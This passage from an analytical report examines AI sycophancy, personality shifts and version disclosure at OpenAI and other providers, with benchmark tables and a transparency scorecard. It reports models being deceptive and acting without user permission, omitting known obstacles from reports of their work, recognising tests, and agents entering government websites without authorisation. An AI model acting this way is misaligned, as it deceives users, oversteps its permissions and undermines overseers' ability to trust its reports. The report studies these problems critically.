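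Outsiders have almost no way to tell whether OpenAI now gives spot checks more weight, because the five release note entries on tone don't mention testers. OpenAI could state in each release note whether its testers had raised concerns and, if they did, why it released the model anyway.

### A release that tests stopped

The best evidence that behaviour can now block a launch comes from GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI postponed the model's launch in September 2026, when it had been planned for release within days or weeks. am730's *新一代AI模型「欺騙」傾向過高 OpenAI煞停發布*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on two ways the model had got worse. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users the truth when reporting back. It also carried out tasks without their permission, sometimes by calling on outside tools and services.

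Honesty is part of an assistant's personality, so the increase in deception was a personality shift. This time, OpenAI detected the shift in testing and stopped the release. The Journal wrote that large AI developers rarely delay a product over safety concerns.

OpenAI would not necessarily also hold back a model for flattering people. Excessive praise does not create the kind of emergency that a model acting without permission can. OpenAI had particular reason to worry about that security risk because its agents had recently got into Australian government websites without authorisation, for which the company apologised.

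OpenAI's standard became harder to work out when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has the same date. According to OpenAI's summary of the results, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Such a model might tell a user that it had finished a program without mentioning that it had been unable to run the code.

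OpenAI withheld one model that was less truthful in its reports to users, then about seven weeks later released two others that had also become less forthcoming in theirs. These decisions may be consistent, because the second decline could have been much smaller and GPT-6.2 may not have had the withheld model's problem with permission. But the summary gives no figure for either model, so outsiders can't tell how much dishonesty OpenAI will accept.

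GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. thezvi concludes that similar scores therefore mean the newer model has got worse. That seems right as a reason for caution, although a model can recognise a test and still behave as it normally would. Test recognition matters for sycophancy because a model may easily spot a test that opens a conversation by asking whether a poem is any good.

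### The less flattering Luna

Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* reports that on 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to be more concise and use less excessive flattery. The update went to people on the free and Go plans and to anyone using ChatGPT without an account. Plus and Pro subscribers get it only after using up their GPT-6 messages.

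OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum to the Luna system card that covers only this update and came out on the same day. This is a change of practice. In May 2025 OpenAI said it published system cards for big new launches, and its addendum on distressed users came out 24 days after the update it covered.

The results were mostly worse than those of the version OpenAI had released three weeks earlier. Infobae (2026) reports these figures from the addendum. HealthBench is OpenAI's set of health questions, and MentalHealthBench tests how a model handles mental health situations.

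| Measure | 7 October version | 29 October version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of answers, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 | −12% |
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 | −2.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 | −4.4 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 | −1.7 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 | −0.8 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 | −3.05 |

The new version also had higher factual error rates on all six of OpenAI's measures, though still lower than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. OpenAI showed the error rates only in a chart.

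The mental health result is probably not noise. The new version's score has a standard error of about 0.97. If the old version's standard error was similar and the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.37, and a gap of 3.05 or more in either direction would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Shorter answers shouldn't explain the fall in the main HealthBench score, because that score is adjusted for length.

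The higher error rates are surprising because shorter answers usually make fewer claims, which gives them fewer chances to be wrong. If an answer makes 20 claims, each with a 1% chance of being false, it has about an 18.2% chance of containing at least one error. If the model cuts its answers by 12% and loses 12% of the claims, that chance should fall to about 16.2%. For it to stay at 18.2%, the error rate per claim would have to rise to about 1.14%. If any of OpenAI's six measures counts answers with at least one error, Luna's error rate per claim has risen by more than that measure shows.

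The cold, concise models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained were no less accurate than the originals, so making Luna less flattering did not have to make it less accurate. OpenAI may have changed other things in the same update, and it has not explained the loss.

The disclosures don't show the benefit of the change. Mixed, an AI website cited by Infobae, pointed out that OpenAI's release note has no example conversations or comparative results on the flattering tone. Infobae's account of the addendum doesn't mention a flattery score either. A developer could measure flattery fairly easily by sending the same prompts to both versions and counting the compliments and, separately, how often each version endorses a bad decision.

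The second count matters more, because endorsement caused the harm in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Tom's Guide expects the update to remove openings like "Excellent question!", which irritate people but do little harm.

OpenAI did not clearly break its May 2025 promises. It tested for the side effects and published the results on the day of the release, which is much better than what happened with HH. It can also argue that reducing flattery is worth a small loss of accuracy, particularly as the new version still makes fewer errors than the model free users had in August. But someone who asks the free version a health question is likely to get a slightly worse answer than they would have three weeks earlier. People would need to know how much less Luna now flatters them to judge whether that was a good trade.

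### Fewer written rules about tone

The Model Spec describes the personality OpenAI wants its models to have. According to its release notes, OpenAI expanded the section on default personality in September 2025. The next month it added guidance on responding to delusions without reinforcing them and a section discouraging emotional reliance on the assistant. In August 2026 it clarified how a model should handle a user's false or unsupported premises, which is directly relevant to sycophancy.

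In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and care for each person's situation. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI removed most of the detailed instructions on style and that tone should now adapt to each person's preferences. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a post by the blogger thezvi, notes that the deleted material included whole sections headed "love humanity" and "be curious", and objects to OpenAI's treating these as matters of style. Overall, thezvi considers the new version similar to the old one.

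Leaving tone to users is reasonable, since people disagree about how chatty an assistant should be, but it gives outsiders less to test against. If ChatGPT becomes noticeably colder next year, a tester will find it harder to show that OpenAI didn't intend the change. Adapting to preferences also risks flattery, because many people prefer it. OpenAI would have to rely on the rules about honesty to limit how far the model goes to please them.

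### How providers compare

Safety comparisons between successive model versions have become common. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers they examined publish them. Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, reports changes in refusal rates and safety scores since Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7, which is more than 200 pages long, compares the model with earlier versions of Opus. xAI used its card for Grok 4.1 to correct an error in its earlier reporting.

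Abraham and Bucknall recorded whether providers publish safety comparisons, but not whether those comparisons cover sycophancy or character. This matters because a model's refusal rate is a poor guide to the rest of its personality, as Ibrahim and colleagues found with their warm models.

The two researchers also scored each provider on how well it documents changes after release. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions worth up to 37 points. The nine providers averaged 16.4 points, or 44.4% of the maximum. OpenAI had the most with 23, followed by Cohere with 22, Anthropic with 20 and Google with 18, while Meta had the fewest with 8. (Cohere comes first by percentage, because the questions about consumer chatbots did not apply to it.) The individual practices are more informative than the totals:

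| Practice | Providers |
|---|---|
| Offer dated or otherwise versioned model names | 9 of 9 |
| Publish release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Publish numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Publish a map from aliases to current snapshots | 2 of 9 |
| Point out safety-relevant changes in release notes | 2 of 9 |
| Name the exact snapshot they evaluated | 1 of 9 |
| Disclose which dated snapshot their chatbot is running | 0 of 7 |
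| Let outsiders match a served model to its evaluation | 0 of 9 |

The row about chatbots matters most to most people. Software developers can request a dated snapshot of a model, but chatbot app users can't find out which snapshot is answering them. Only Mistral, a French developer, includes its chatbot updates in the notes it publishes for software developers.

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but its API offers snapshots with names like gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card doesn't explain how these names correspond. Without knowing which snapshot was tested, someone who gets a worse result than OpenAI's can't tell whether the model has changed or OpenAI tested a different one. Anthropic comes closest to solving this problem. Its Opus 4.7 card states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, although some dangerous-capability results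 are the highest from several internal versions.

One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not rescore the providers, so nobody knows how closely a second rater would have agreed. Meta's API was also partly closed to outsiders during the study, which limited what the researchers could check. The Scorecard measures documentation rather than stability. OpenAI came first even though it has had more publicly documented personality shifts than any other company, though its own disclosures may partly explain that count.

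Developers could identify model versions more precisely. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each deployment with a content hash, a code calculated from its files. Anyone who notes the code when testing a model can later check whether the deployment has changed. OpenAI or Anthropic could publish similar codes without revealing a model's weights, but users would have to trust the company to report them honestly unless an independent auditor checked them.

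Contracts are another obstacle. Six of the nine providers have terms that ban benchmarking or restrict competing uses so broadly that they might cover it. Companies sometimes enforce such terms. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access under a clause on competing products, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. A dispute between two rivals doesn't mean that Anthropic would act against a university, but the possibility might deter a cautious researcher. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest.

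### Pressure from regulators and courts

All of OpenAI's May 2025 commitments were voluntary. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, including documentation and monitoring after release, and a code of practice sets out how to meet them. But Abraham and Bucknall point out that these rules often depend on whether a change is "material" or "substantial", without clearly defining either word. The European Commission has suggested a threshold based on computing power, which applies mainly to fine-tuning. This threshold is a poor guide to personality changes, because editing a system prompt requires no training and can still alter every answer.

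Abraham and Bucknall suggest replacing the vague terms with three triggers:

- A large change in benchmark results or refusals, or a new dangerous ability, would require a full re-evaluation.
- A measurable drift in the model's answers to a large set of prompts would require updated documentation.
- Any change to a component such as the system prompt, the safety filters or the thinking time would require a notice within a fixed period.

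The rule on components would have covered OpenAI's cuts to thinking time in January 2026 and Anthropic's word limit in Claude Code, whether or not either company expected users to notice. HH would probably have escaped the rule on capabilities, and the rule on drift would have caught it only if the prompts included the kind of personal conversation where it behaved badly. Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations. They warn that providers may learn to do well on the chosen prompts while their models drift elsewhere, which is a good reason to change the prompts regularly.

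Some of the pressure on developers in the United States comes from state governments. Arizona attorney general Kris Mayes sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, according to Tom's Guide. She alleges that the company concealed features that make ChatGPT extraordinarily obliging and particularly sycophantic, and that it did so to keep people, including minors, on the platform as long as possible.

Arizona alleges concealment for commercial gain, while OpenAI has admitted only that its tests missed the flattery of April 2025, which it calls an accident. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's reporting on the choice of HH is evidence that OpenAI pursued a measure of success that flattery can raise. To show that the company wanted the flattery and hid it, Arizona would need internal records of what the people who approved the releases knew.
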